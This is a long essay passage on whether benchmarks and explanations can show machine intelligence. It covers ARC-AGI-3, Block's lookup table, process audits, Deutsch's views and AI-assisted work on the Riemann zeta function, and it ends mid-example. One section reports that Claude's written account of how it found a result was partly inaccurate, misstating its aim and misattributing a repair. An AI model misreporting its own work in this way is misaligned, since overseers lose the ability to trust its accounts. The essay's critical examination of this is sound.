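Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzles, Witness, offers a check on this. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, a statistical tie with Claude Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, Opus 5 was well ahead of Anthropic's Fable models, which scored around 20%. Its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was also far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, where Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%.

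The results on individual games were more suggestive. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on games of that type, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic trained the model on.

Greg Kamradt, president of ARC Prize, replied that one bad game could be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite being far behind overall. In addition, a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though by much less.

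Kamradt is right about the single game, but the difference in the overall gains is harder to dismiss. The gains aren't directly comparable, though, because the two tests have different scales and ARC-AGI-3's squared rule inflates improvements from a low base. The tie with Fable 5 is better evidence because it doesn't depend on comparing gains. It suggests that part of Opus 5's lead on ARC-AGI-3 was specific to that test. Training on lookalike games is the obvious explanation, though there could be others.

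### Does a high score show efficient learning?

The best reason to think so is that the hidden games are new to both the models and people. GPT-6 Astra with its adapter took fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that it took 51.7% fewer on average. A system that had only memorised games couldn't do this, because it would have to use moves to discover the rules of each new one. ARC Prize had also checked that random play almost never gets past the introductory levels.

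The series has also been a decent early signal. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low for years while developers made language models larger, then jumped when models learned to reason at length before answering. *ARC-AGI-3* points out that the same reasoning ability later made AI coding tools widely useful. This is only one episode, but a test of narrow puzzle skill would have been less likely to detect that ability.

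Critics can reply that a test with new games may still measure skill at one kind of game. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises this objection to Chollet's whole approach. The December contest results support it. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, using a system that runs offline, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes contest entries as purpose-built. Faisal also mentions a model trained from scratch that reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard with only 76 million parameters, far fewer than a modern chatbot has. If specialised systems can do this well, a high score can't by itself show that a system learns efficiently in general. A high score is better evidence about a general model such as Astra, which also writes software and proves theorems, but then the argument relies partly on those other abilities.

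A more basic problem is that the score leaves out most of what Chollet's definition includes. The definition divides by prior knowledge and experience, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions in the game. A model trained on a million similar games would get the same score as a model that had never seen one if they made the same moves. Rules on harnesses don't help because the practice happens during training. ARC Prize tries to limit the benefit of that practice by keeping the hidden games different from the public ones, but this probably works better against copying than against broad training on small puzzle games.

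The measure also leaves out the cost of computing. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers at most $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game solved, or at most about $21 a game. Astra used moves more efficiently but cost at least 16 times as much per game. The price will probably fall quickly, but a measure that included it would have ranked the humans first in September.

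The results are therefore good evidence that leading models can learn the rules of a small, closed, unfamiliar game with no more trial and error than people need, but much weaker evidence that they learn efficiently overall, because nobody has counted what went into their training. Developers could help by disclosing how many puzzle games they trained their models on. Testers could compare scores on ARC-AGI-3 with scores on private sets like Witness, ideally using the same scoring rule and harness.

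ARC Prize never intended one set of puzzles to determine whether AI has reached AGI. Its stated criterion (ARC Prize, 2025) is that AGI will have arrived when nobody can find tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than the use of known ones. The criterion was public before ARC-AGI-3 existed, though critics may still see each new test as raising the standard after models do well. A drawback of the criterion is that no score can show that it has been met, because someone might always think of another task.

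## The view that intelligence depends on how an answer is produced

ARC-AGI-3 counts a model's moves but doesn't measure how the model chose them. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think that no test of this kind can establish intelligence, because two systems could behave identically while only one was intelligent. Their best-known argument uses a hypothetical machine that would be impossible to build.

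### A list of every conversation

The philosopher Ned Block wrote *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to refute the idea that intelligence is purely a matter of behaviour. He first made that idea as strong as he could. Turing's game relies on a human judge, and people are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist by giving stock replies to key words such as "father" and "everybody", and his secretary asked him to leave the room during a conversation with it. Block therefore removed the judge and revised the idea to say that intelligence (at least in conversation) is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say. People who are paralysed or playing dumb still have this capacity, so they aren't counterexamples.

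Block's argument against it has four premises:

1. If the view is right, anything that can reply sensibly to whatever a person types during an hour is intelligent.
2. A person can type only a finite number of things in an hour. A very large team could therefore, in principle, list every possible hour-long conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible.
3. A simple machine could use this list to converse. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After the person's next sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth, and so on.
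4. This machine has no intelligence.

The view is therefore wrong, and whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour. Block calls this conclusion psychologism. The argument doesn't depend on the test lasting an hour, since a longer list would cover a longer test.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers worked out every reply beforehand. If it prints a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block doesn't extend this criticism to every machine that people build. He says a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as children have their own even though their parents worked hard to produce it.

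Another objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent" by adding a condition about internal processing. He replies with an example in which Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves in the other game. Onlookers think Jones is a genius until they learn the method, but learning it doesn't change what they mean by "intelligent".

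Block doesn't require a machine to think as people do. He imagines Martians who write for human journals and make films that humans enjoy, but whose minds work very differently from ours. He says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He excludes one kind of process and leaves the rest open, saying only that the acceptable kinds have a certain "richness", which may involve general principles of learning and problem solving. That is enough to refute a definition, just as one can reject a definition of life that covers paper clips without having a better one, but it doesn't much help a tester, who needs to know what to look for.

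### How long a table could keep talking

The list would be enormous. Suppose that people type with 50 different characters and that a conversation is 1,000 characters long, which is about a minute of speech. The number of possible strings is

50^1,000 = 10^(1,000 × log₁₀ 50) ≈ 10^1,699

and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Most of these strings are gibberish, and some economies are possible. Block describes a version of the machine that stores a single reply to each thing the person might type at each point. If the person types half the characters, only those 500 multiply the entries, but 50^500 is still about 10^849.

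Block anticipated this objection and gave his own figure of 10^1,500 conversations for an hour-long test. He replied that the view he is attacking says what intelligence *is*, so it has to hold in every possible case, and a logically possible machine can refute it even if physics forbids that machine. He is right, but his conclusion is therefore less relevant to anyone who has to judge a real machine.

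In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts Block's logic but still defends the test. He thinks one side sees intelligence as like a cold, which has a hidden cause, so a child can fake the symptoms to stay off school. The other side sees it as like fluency in Italian, since nobody could speak perfect Italian for an hour without being fluent. Shieber argues that, given very weak assumptions about physics, passing a conversation test can be overwhelming statistical evidence that a system isn't a lookup table.

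In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber calculated how long a table could last. English is quite predictable, so he allowed only 5 bits of information per word, or 16.7 bits a second at 200 words a minute. Each extra bit doubles the number of conversations that the table has to cover, which gives

longest conversation in seconds = log₂(storage in bits) ÷ 16.7

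He then let the table fill the universe, with one bit in every cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres wide. The table would hold roughly 2^610 bits, which gives a limit of about 37 seconds (610 ÷ 16.7). Making the universe ten times as wide would add just over half a second. Signals also need time to travel to and from the distant parts of the table, which reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a realistic storage density would have a limit of less than 6 seconds.

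The same formula applies to a language model. A model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits. If it used all of this space to store a table of conversations, the table would cover only 2.6 seconds of conversation, or about nine words. Models can talk sensibly for hours, so they must do something other than look up whole conversations.

### What the size argument leaves open

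Block could point out that this reply relies on a fact about the machine's internal workings. He considered a similar proposal, that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without an explosive amount of searching, and said that anyone who adds such a condition has conceded that the process matters. Shieber can agree, since his point is that testers can learn about the process from behaviour. The two therefore disagree less than they seem to. Behaviour is evidence of intelligence on both accounts, and for practical purposes it may be very strong evidence.

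Even without a complete table, a machine could be unintelligent and still pass the Turing test. Block suggests one that combines a fairly small number of stored conversations with tricks like Weizenbaum's. This machine would not have to be perfect, because people misread sentences, get bored and ramble. Shieber says he has answered Block's objection to the test but has not shown that passing it is sufficient for intelligence.

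The size argument also doesn't support most benchmarks. It works for conversation because nobody can list everything a person might say. But a table with 2,500 rows, which is small enough to store easily, would get full marks on Humanity's Last Exam, and a contaminated model may contain part of such a table. The hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 and unsolved mathematical problems offer much better protection against this.

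### From tables to language models

In 2023, Microsoft researchers gave GPT-4 a wide range of unusual tasks, many inspired by psychologists' work on intelligence, and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. The philosopher Grzankowski (2024) objects in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* that they studied only the model's inputs and outputs.

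Grzankowski accepts that GPT-4 wasn't following a script like Block's machine, but he worries that a system can be flexible and still not understand anything. He illustrates this with a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. An octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns the statistical patterns in the messages that two castaways send each other. It then cuts the cable and answers both of them itself. The octopus learns as it goes, but Grzankowski thinks it doesn't know English, because it doesn't choose its signals for what they mean.

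To explain how a physical system could do that, Grzankowski borrows an account from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Suppose an animal's brain reliably enters a certain state when there is fruit overhead. This is only a correlation at first, but the state may come to trigger reaching because reaching at those moments gets the animal fed. Dretske would then say that the state represents fruit, and that what it represents helps explain the reaching. The animal acquires this link between state and movement through learning, whereas an engineer builds the equivalent link between temperature and the switch into a thermostat. Grzankowski thinks training could create such a link in a neural network.

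This improves on Block's "richness" because researchers can look for internal states that stand for the subject matter and affect the answers. Grzankowski is encouraged by a network that seems to use an internal picture of an Othello board, but not by a small language model that finishes a sentence about John and Mary by eliminating whichever name has appeared twice. The octopus example is less persuasive than Block's table because nobody wrote the octopus's replies in advance. Whether it would still fail to understand English after enough learning is close to the question the example was supposed to settle.

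Grzankowski also gives a practical reason to care about process. Two models that assess mortgage applications might both have approved no Hispanic applicants. One relies on a financially irrelevant property that, by coincidence, picks out exactly those applicants. The other represents each applicant's ethnicity and uses it. Both are unacceptable, but they have different faults. They would also give different answers once the coincidence ended, which their past decisions wouldn't reveal.

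In *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière likewise wants AI companies to stop chasing high scores and to uncover the mechanisms behind their systems' behaviour. In the subtitle, he blames Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good when people make it their target.

Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, traces the habit of judging AI only by its outputs to Turing. In Konigsberg's account, Turing's game was a practical shortcut that also set a rule about what counts as evidence, and each later generation of testers inherited that rule. Konigsberg compares this to behaviourism, which from 1913 to the late 1950s persuaded many psychologists to study only what they could observe from outside. Psychologists made progress on reasoning and memory after they gave up this restriction, and Konigsberg thinks AI researchers should give it up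 too, while continuing to use evidence from behaviour.

The historical claim is doubtful, because a government that pays for speech recognition wants to know the error rate and would probably have measured it even if Turing had never written about thinking machines. The comparison with psychology is better, but it also works against Konigsberg's claim that better benchmarks can't answer questions about process. Psychologists who study memory and reasoning still rely largely on behaviour, such as the mistakes people make and how long they take. Pfungst explained Clever Hans's answers without examining the horse's brain. A well-designed series of experiments can often show how an answer was produced, even though a fixed set of questions with an answer key can't.

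### Seven features of a process

In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) want to measure the process directly. They regard a finished proof or painting as only a trace of the work behind it and think intelligence consists of that work, including the failed attempts. AI developers train their models mostly on the traces, because people rarely record the rest of the work.

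Richardson and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a machine can match a person. With weak equivalence, it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, which is all that the Turing test requires. With hard equivalence, it also uses the same step-by-step procedure and the same basic operations, which is too strict a requirement for a computer. They propose an intermediate standard, strong equivalence, under which the machine and the person must share seven features of the process but can implement them differently.

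| Feature | What an observer checks | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and revision | Does the solver make real attempts, and do the failures shape the final result? | New information midway |
| Extension over time | Does earlier work change how the solver does later work? | Return in a later session |
| Engagement with uncertainty | Does the solver notice a badly posed problem and hold off from a confident answer? | Badly posed problem |
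| Feedback from the material | Do results change the course of the work? | New information midway |
| Framing | Does the solver form or revise its own view of what matters? | Badly posed problem; challenge |
| Accountability to others | Does a good objection change the solver's approach? | Challenge |
| Formation | Does the work change how the solver approaches the next problem? | Return in a later session |

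People and machines would take the same tests, called process audits. One audit gives the solver a badly posed problem, which lacks the information needed for a single answer but is worded as if it had one. In another, the tester introduces new information partway through and sees whether the solver changes course. In a third, the tester challenges the solver's current answer and sees whether the solver deals with the objection, gives in, or just writes more. In the last, the solver gets the same or a related problem in a later session (weeks or months later for people), after the tester has removed any stored record of the first session. Raters then score the steps a machine took or what a person said while thinking aloud.

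Richardson and colleagues haven't run these audits, but they have used published research to rate nine kinds of AI system, from the prompting methods of 2022 to systems that automate scientific research. By their ratings, all nine carry out trial and revision, although reasoning models without tools do so only on hard problems. Seven respond to feedback. None has any of the other five features, although some produce text that suggests they do. No system gets credit for framing the problem, for example, because a person always supplies the objective.

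Some of these standards seem too strict. A student in an exam doesn't choose the questions either. A person whose brain injury prevents them from forming new long-term memories would probably fail the return test, but might reason well within a single conversation. Richardson and colleagues also accept that a solver could reach a worse answer and still score higher on these features. A beginner who tries five approaches and fails might therefore outscore an expert who sees the solution at once. That makes sense in a study of how people develop skills, but it is odd in a measure of intelligence.

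The audits would be useful even to someone who rejects the definition, because they detect failures that a final score hides. Richardson and colleagues discuss Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million choices people made in psychology experiments. It predicts human choices very well, but it often still fits people's choices when testers remove the instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it doesn't use what the instructions mean. In another study they cite, people and leading AI agents did thirty cognitive tasks, and researchers could tell the two groups apart by measuring how they worked, even where their results were equally good.

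All this evidence still comes from behaviour, though it covers much more behaviour than the final answer. Block's machine could pass most of the audits if its programmers had listed enough false starts and changes of mind. That possibility is safe to ignore because of the argument from size.

### Two scientists and a falling object

Some of these disagreements come from different ideas of what understanding is. Huili Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), set out the options with an example of two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. (This is a different Chen from the one who led the *Nature* essay on general intelligence.) LOOK-UP has a table of measurements. EQUATION uses the formula

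*d* = ½*gt*²

where *d* is the distance, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. On a test whose questions mostly match entries in the table, LOOK-UP gets 83% right. EQUATION gets only 76%, because its formula ignores air resistance.

"Dr Benchmark" concludes that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding, while "Dr Decode" chooses EQUATION because it represents how distance depends on time. They agree on every fact about the programs. Dr Decode holds a model-based account, on which understanding consists of having the right internal structure, such as a representation of how the parts of a system depend on each other. On an ability-based account, understanding consists of what the system can do, and internal structure matters only insofar as it affects that.

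An ability-based account doesn't have to side with LOOK-UP. If the table has entries for 2 and 3 seconds but not for 2.5, LOOK-UP has no answer for 2.5 seconds, whereas EQUATION gives

½ × 9.8 × 2.5² ≈ 30.6 metres

Anyone who cares about performance on new cases can therefore prefer EQUATION without looking inside either program. Dr Benchmark mistakenly equated the ability with the score on one test.

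Huili Chen and colleagues don't choose between the accounts, and each has a problem. Someone with a model-based view has to say which internal properties count. Having those properties can't be enough, since we wouldn't credit a person with understanding Newton's law if their brain encoded it but they kept misapplying it. Someone with an ability-based view has to infer a general ability from a finite number of answers. EQUATION's success in a vacuum, for example, doesn't show how well it would do with a feather in the wind.

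Either account can include further requirements. One is that the system acquired its model or ability through the right kind of contact with the subject, such as data that came from real strawberries. Another is that the system has experiences, which might be necessary for understanding love or grief. This second requirement can't currently be tested, because there is no accepted way to measure experience in a machine.

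The framework's most useful distinction is between what understanding consists of and what is evidence for it. On a model-based account, a benchmark score can only be indirect evidence. On an ability-based account, the score could in principle be part of the ability itself, but researchers nearly always want to draw conclusions beyond the questions they asked. In practice, both accounts require an inference from the score and a reason to think it is sound.

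### Do we ask more of machines than of people?

The position paper *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved for Ourselves* argues that researchers apply a double standard when they require an account of how AI works internally. We trust people in dangerous jobs because of how they behave, without scanning their brains, and doctors prescribe lithium and give anaesthetics without a complete account of how either works. The paper proposes judging every method of understanding AI by how well it predicts what models do, including in unfamiliar conditions. In a pilot with one small model, predictions based on its internal activity were no better than chance on unfamiliar material, while predictions based on features of its behaviour were still good.

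Turing made a similar argument when he said that we can't verify what goes on inside other people either. Konigsberg replies that we know a great deal about other people besides what they say. When somebody reports a pain, we know that they have a nervous system like ours, a body that can be injured and a childhood in which they learned what pain is. Grzankowski makes the same point about tests of intelligence. If a child passes a test that adults pass by thinking, the child probably passed it by thinking too, because children's brains are so similar to adults'. Even a crow that bends a straw into a tool has a brain related to ours by evolution. A language model has no such connection to us, and it was trained on far more text than any person could read, so a test that works on children may not work on it.

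The accusation is fair when the question is only whether something works. Only lithium's effects matter, and doctors learn about those from patients like the ones they will treat. A hospital considering an AI system for reading X-rays can likewise test it on X-rays. The accusation is much weaker when someone uses a score to claim a general ability. In Riemer and Peter's example, a bar exam score doesn't measure whether the candidate can follow an ordinary conversation with a client. We can assume that a person has this ability, but we have to check whether a machine does.

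This makes evidence for machine intelligence harder to collect, but not impossible. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, go too far in the other direction. They separate human-level intelligence (thinking as well as people do) from human-like intelligence (thinking by similar processes), and they reserve "true intelligence" for systems built on principles they draw from human cognition. They define mimicry as reproducing the outward signs of a capacity without the mechanism that the capacity is ordinarily thought to require. But ideas about the required mechanism come mostly from studying humans and other animals, so this standard could exclude Block's Martians.

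After years of trade and shared science with the Martians, nearly everyone would have accepted that they were intelligent before any psychologist investigated how their minds worked. The Martians shared no ancestry with us, but they had done so many different things, often in new situations, that a trick was no longer a reasonable explanation. If people discovered that the Martians were following an enormous list of responses, they would be right to change their minds. Until then, the Martians' varied behaviour would be good evidence of intelligence, and similar behaviour by a machine should be good evidence too.

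## The view that a general intelligence shows itself by explaining what it does

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, also thinks that no fixed list of tasks can establish intelligence, but he would look for evidence in explanations. He believes that people are generally intelligent because they create new explanations, and that they do this by choosing their own problems. A machine with the same ability could tell us what it had worked on, how, and why.

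### Why no list of tasks will do

*Creative blocks* (Deutsch, 2012), an essay in the magazine *Aeon*, compares two programs. One converts temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and a table of inputs and correct outputs could specify it completely. The other is supposed to produce new explanations of dark matter, the unseen mass that astronomers infer from the motion of galaxies. Nobody can write such a table for the second program, because anyone who could list the acceptable explanations would already have found them. Deutsch concludes that general intelligence "cannot be specified" as other features of a program can.

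This is a good argument against answer keys like the one for Humanity's Last Exam, but a tester can often recognise a good answer without having it in advance. Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, can confirm a proof that nobody had thought of before. Deutsch's 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* suggests why he wouldn't accept such a check for explanations. The ancient Greeks explained winter by the sadness of the goddess Demeter, whose daughter spent part of each year in the underworld. The story fitted the weather in Greece, but a story about an angry god would have fitted equally well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a better explanation because it is hard to vary. Changing its details would stop it from accounting for the seasons. Both explanations would pass a simple check against Greek weather, so somebody has to criticise them as well.

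In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch argues that a general intelligence also sets its own goals. A chess engine searches for moves towards a goal its programmers set. A general intelligence could also play chess, but it could prefer an interesting move to a winning one, invent a new game or refuse to play. It therefore has "no fixed, testable criterion" for a successful output. Deutsch illustrates the problem with an imaginary school that teaches disobedience and gives extra credit to pupils who skip the exam.

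A low score might then mean only that the system wasn't interested. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch similarly attributes most differences in what people can do to what they know and want, except in cases of brain damage. He also thinks that anything able to create explanations could in principle understand whatever people can, given enough speed and memory. On that view, there is no scale of general intelligence for a test to measure. Patel objects that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQs. Deutsch suggests that some unmeasured feature of their upbringing might be responsible, but he gives no evidence of what it was. Even if Deutsch is right about what everyone could do in principle, people who use AI still need to know what a system can do now.

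### GPT-8 and quantum gravity

Deutsch did accept one test, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put to him by live link on 24 September 2025 while in Berlin to collect an award, as Telecomlive's *Would that be enough to convince you* reports. Altman asked about a future model, "GPT-8", that had worked out quantum gravity, a theory that would reconcile quantum mechanics with Einstein's account of gravity. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*, he added that the model could tell the story of how it did this and "why it decided to work on that". Deutsch agreed that this would show general intelligence.

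The test combines a solution, an account of the method and a choice of problem. Deutsch's comments emphasise the last two. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that people know other people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". He had told Patel that a wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest runs a more sophisticated program than any robot does, but that only humans can sit round a fire and tell a story about a wolf. He considers storytelling the same kind of thing as explaining.

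Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sets a similar standard in Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). He says a system with "true creativity" would also come up with the right questions, an ability he thinks separates great scientists from good ones.

Deutsch's agreement seems to conflict with his earlier claim, in Digital Trends' *the father of quantum computing believes AGI will be a person*, that the sign of AGI would be a theory of what general intelligence is, rather than anything in the machine. The 2019 essay offers a way to reconcile the two. There he expects people to know an AGI when they see one, but doubts that this partial ability to recognise success would help anyone build it. He can therefore accept Altman's example as a case people would recognise, while denying that it gives developers a target to train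 for.

Windows Central objects that a model could solve quantum gravity and still be poor at other subjects. Judging from the interview with Patel, Deutsch would probably reply that anything that can create such an explanation can in principle create any other. But this reply assumes his theory that the ability to create explanations is universal, which is one of the things a test should check.

### Two thirds of the zeros

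AI systems have since solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. In August 2026 Anthropic published unusually full records of how one result came about, so that case can be compared with Altman's example.

The result concerns the zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all of the function's important zeros (points where it equals zero) lie on one vertical line. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. In a second session it directed about 60 copies of itself, while Sumner mostly sent encouragement. It raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, though it didn't prove the hypothesis.

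The main idea came from a failure. Claude had told one copy to build a matrix from the prime numbers and limit how many negative eigenvalues (numbers that characterise a matrix) it could have. That would have limited the number of zeros off the line. The copy found no negative eigenvalues at all, so the method gave no useful information about the zeros. It then counted the positive ones. Let *N* be the number of zeros in some range, *s* the number of different zeros on the line, and *p* the number of pairs off it (zeros off the line always come in pairs). Each zero on the line and each pair off it adds at most one positive eigenvalue, and the primes show that there are at least ¾*N* of these, ignoring small errors. So

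*s* + *p* ≥ ¾*N*, and *s* + 2*p* ≤ *N*

*s* = 2(*s* + *p*) − (*s* + 2*p*) ≥ 1½*N* − *N* = ½*N*

At least half of the zeros are therefore on the line. Sumner then asked for two thirds, and another copy found a stronger inequality that gave that result. Anthropic's mathematicians checked the argument, and Claude helped produce a version that Lean verified.

The result was new, so it met the solution part of the test, though for a much smaller problem than quantum gravity. Claude also described its method in an appendix to its paper, *More Than Two Thirds of the Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function* (2026), and at greater length in Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude compiled from the logs without human editing.

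These accounts are detailed but not wholly reliable. In the appendix, Claude wrote that the successful line of work "was not aimed at proportions of zeros at all". But Claude's instructions to the copy, quoted in the longer account, named a result about proportions as the prize. Claude had also credited one repair to the wrong reviewer, but corrected this after checking the logs. The crucial step is the hardest to trace. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found*, an annotated transcript, lacks the model's private reasoning, and the argument appears all at once after about 37 minutes of near-silence. A script from over an hour earlier had already calculated part of it, in a column that the copy didn't explain.

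Claude only partly met the requirement to choose the problem. Sumner chose the Riemann hypothesis and set the target of two thirds, although Claude had guessed three minutes earlier that he would ask for it. But when Sumner asked for new directions, Claude proposed seven, gave its reasons and decided which to pursue, and one of them led to the result.

### A proof that nobody yet understands

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and two independent groups confirmed the next day that it is correct.

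Alpöge chose the problem. After he graduated in 2014, he called solving it "my dream", according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. He also chose the approach, starting from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that this proof relies on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced the technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. They worked together for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

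Claude's account of its part is not available in a usable form. Alpöge held back the version Claude wrote because he considered it unreadable. He put its length at more than 250,000 pages, but International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1 Million Prize* (2026) reports that he apologised for a joke about that figure. His own four-page note relies on a machine-written summary for Claude's steps, and he warns that this part "might make zero sense". Kevin Buzzard, who helped to verify the proof, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that mathematicians know it is correct but "we just don't know what the proof is". The proof clearly meets only one of the three parts of Altman's test, the requirement for a solution.

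Even the solution differs from the one in Altman's example. The Riemann hypothesis had a fixed criterion of success, because Riemann had stated exactly what to prove and Lean could check a proof. Nobody can write down the theory of quantum gravity for a checker to confirm. In November, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page paper with GPT-6 Astra on a new approach to the problem, but Inc. Russia cautions that it isn't yet a full theory.

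The proofs still count against Deutsch's picture of AI. His 2019 essay contrasts general intelligence with programs that improve by narrowing their search to moves that lead to a fixed goal. Claude had a fixed goal in August, but it invented its own intermediate problems, abandoned one and reversed another. This is hard to describe without crediting Claude with new ideas, at least in mathematics.

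Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* considers the possibility that models can solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. The mathematics educator Grant Sanderson had expected something like this. In Patel's interview *Grant Sanderson*, Patel recalls asking him three years earlier whether a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would amount to AGI, and Sanderson replied that it would be just another benchmark. Open problems are also a poor basis for a score. In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, but nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many problems its models had tried.

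### Is the account just more output?

A model's account of what it did is also an output, and Deutsch holds that outputs alone can't prove intelligence. His writings suggest that he would treat the account as an explanation, which people can criticise. They can ask why the model took one step and not another, and whether the account would still be coherent if they changed a detail. This makes an account more informative than an answer alone, but a coherent account can still be false.

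Language models are also trained on many scientists' memoirs, and could produce a convincing tale of false starts and sudden insight. Deutsch could reply that a model can copy the style of such a tale, but the details of a new discovery have to fit a solution nobody had described before. That is fair, but details that fit only show that the model understands the solution, and it could have made up the history afterwards. The logs from August are better evidence than Claude's story because outsiders can check the story against them. Experiments on whether models' stated reasons are accurate are also relevant.

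The test also needs a judge who can follow the explanation. Deutsch accepts this. He complains that even Turing's test requires "a thinking judge", and his belief that people can understand any explanation, given enough time and memory, implies that a suitable judge will always exist. That judge might need a long time. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team has already cut the Riemann proof to about 76,000 lines, but specialists may take months or years to understand it.

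The requirement to choose one's own problem seems the weakest part of the test, since students who work on problems set by others can still be intelligent. Deutsch would probably say that the students could have refused. That would make the ability to choose the criterion, and neither case in 2026 tested it, because people set the problem before Claude started. Developers train these models to do what users ask. If a tester told a model to pick its own problem, the model would still be following an instruction, which is the same paradox as in the disobedience exam.

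### The Lovelace test

In 2001 the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord and his colleagues Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed the Lovelace test, which has nearly the opposite requirement. They named it after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not originate anything because it could do only what people knew how to order it to do. A machine passes if it produces something through a repeatable process, not a hardware fault, and its designers can't explain how it did so from their knowledge of its design, stored knowledge and basic functions.

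Deutsch and Altman want the machine to explain what it does, whereas Bringsjord and his colleagues want its makers to be unable to explain it. Claude's argument about the zeros might satisfy both requirements, because Claude explained the mathematics clearly and Anthropic can't say what happened inside the model during those 37 minutes.

The Lovelace test is probably too easy for modern AI. Engineers can describe in general terms how they trained a language model, but they can't trace how it arrived at a particular sentence. If the test requires them to explain an output in that much detail, a model could pass with a dull limerick as easily as with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The same model could also later fail, without having changed, if researchers worked out how it functions. It would be strange to call it less creative for that reason, since Einstein wouldn't have been less original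 if a neuroscientist had discovered exactly how he thought of relativity.

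## Is there one general ability to measure?

Legg and Hutter's formula gives every agent a single number, and Artificial Analysis gives one to every major language model, but Deutsch doubts that general intelligence comes in degrees. Psychologists have had the same argument about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. He attributed this to a general ability, which he called *g*, and worked out how to estimate it from test scores. Researchers now use methods derived from his on language models.

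### How a table of scores yields a factor

Suppose that five models take three tests, with these invented results:

| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 60 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| C | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| E | 70 | 90 | 40 |

The method uses only the correlations between tests, so it makes no difference that coding is the hardest test and knowledge the easiest. The correlations are 0.8 for maths and knowledge, 0.8 for maths and coding, and 0.7 for knowledge and coding.

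Now assume that one hidden variable, the factor, influences all three scores, and that everything else that influences a score is peculiar to that test. A test's correlation with the factor is called its loading. On this assumption, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings:

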